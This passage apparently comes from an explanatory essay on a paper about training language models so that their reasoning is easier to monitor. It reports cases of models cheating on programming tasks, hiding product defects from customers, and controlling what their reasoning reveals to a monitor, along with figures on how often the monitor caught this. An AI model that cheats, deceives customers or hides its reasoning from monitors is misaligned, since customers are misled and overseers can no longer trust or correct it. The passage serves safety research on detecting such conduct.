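A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), uses this reward on its own after other training has damaged the reasoning. It concentrates the training on the least informative reasoning and penalises changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that the model can't easily give old words a new private meaning. In bottleneck terms, it retrains g while keeping f nearly fixed.

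The reasoning can then become more informative in two ways, through revelation or replacement. Suppose the dispatcher has been sending robots on detours without mentioning them. Under revelation, it continues the detours but starts mentioning them in its reasoning. Under replacement, it starts sending robots directly, and its reasoning correctly describes a direct trip. The reward is no higher for one than for the other, but the difference matters to the overseer because revelation improves the readout of an existing goal, while replacement changes what the agent does.

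In two experiments, models misbehaved less after the new training, and a monitor caught a larger share of the remaining misbehavior. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model initially cheated in 86.3% of its programming attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. The second used GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned to conceal product defects from customers through training on artificial documents. After the new training, its rate of denying the defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

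Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. The table shows misbehaviour that the monitor missed, as a percentage of attempts. The two middle columns are hypothetical. Each combines the old value of one rate with the new value of the other.

| Task | Before | If only the monitor's catch rate had changed | If only the behaviour had changed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
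| Programming | 85 | 54 | 26 | 17 |
| Customer support | 34 | 4 | 15 | 2 |

Most of the improvement in programming came from better behaviour, whereas in customer support the higher catch rate mattered more. Anwar and colleagues found further support for the programming result when they combined reasoning from one version of the model with code-writing by the other. Most of the gain in correct code came from the new reasoning. The old model would already have written correct code after such reasoning, but it rarely reasoned that way itself.

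The higher catch rate is weaker evidence than it seems that training made the agent reveal its cheating, because the cheating that remains may be the kind that was always easiest to spot. To tell which explanation is right, the hospital would have to compare the same kinds of order before and after training and check whether the cheating that persists now appears in the agent's reasoning.

The method also helped models that had not been deliberately trained to conceal anything. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. On three collections of harmful requests, models trained with the method became easier to monitor from both their text and their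 activations. For one of these collections, a linear probe's balanced accuracy at predicting an unsafe answer rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, so a model answering safely more often can't by itself explain the rise.

Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't also get better at controlling what its reasoning shows. They found no meaningful increase in this control on the science questions after allowing for length. But developers may not know how much control a model has to begin with. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model, according to a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released the model.

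### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A model's reasoning can be clear, and can even predict its answer, without contributing to that answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore use an existing test in which they cut the reasoning off at successive points and have the model continue from each point many times. They count a stretch of reasoning as consequential if adding it changes the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points.

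On the science questions, only 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts contained such a stretch. Training for brevity lowered this to 37.4%, and the information reward raised it back to about 41%, although the margins of error overlap. The figure was 15% for a smaller model judging everyday moral disputes. In many of the other texts, every step may have contributed a little, or the answer may have been fixed before the model began to write.

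The test also can't distinguish a reason for a choice from an announcement of it. If the dispatcher has already chosen the charger and then writes "I will send it to the charger", that sentence may sharply raise the probability of the order that follows. An overseer could use that sentence to stop the robot in time, but still wouldn't know why the dispatcher chose the charger.
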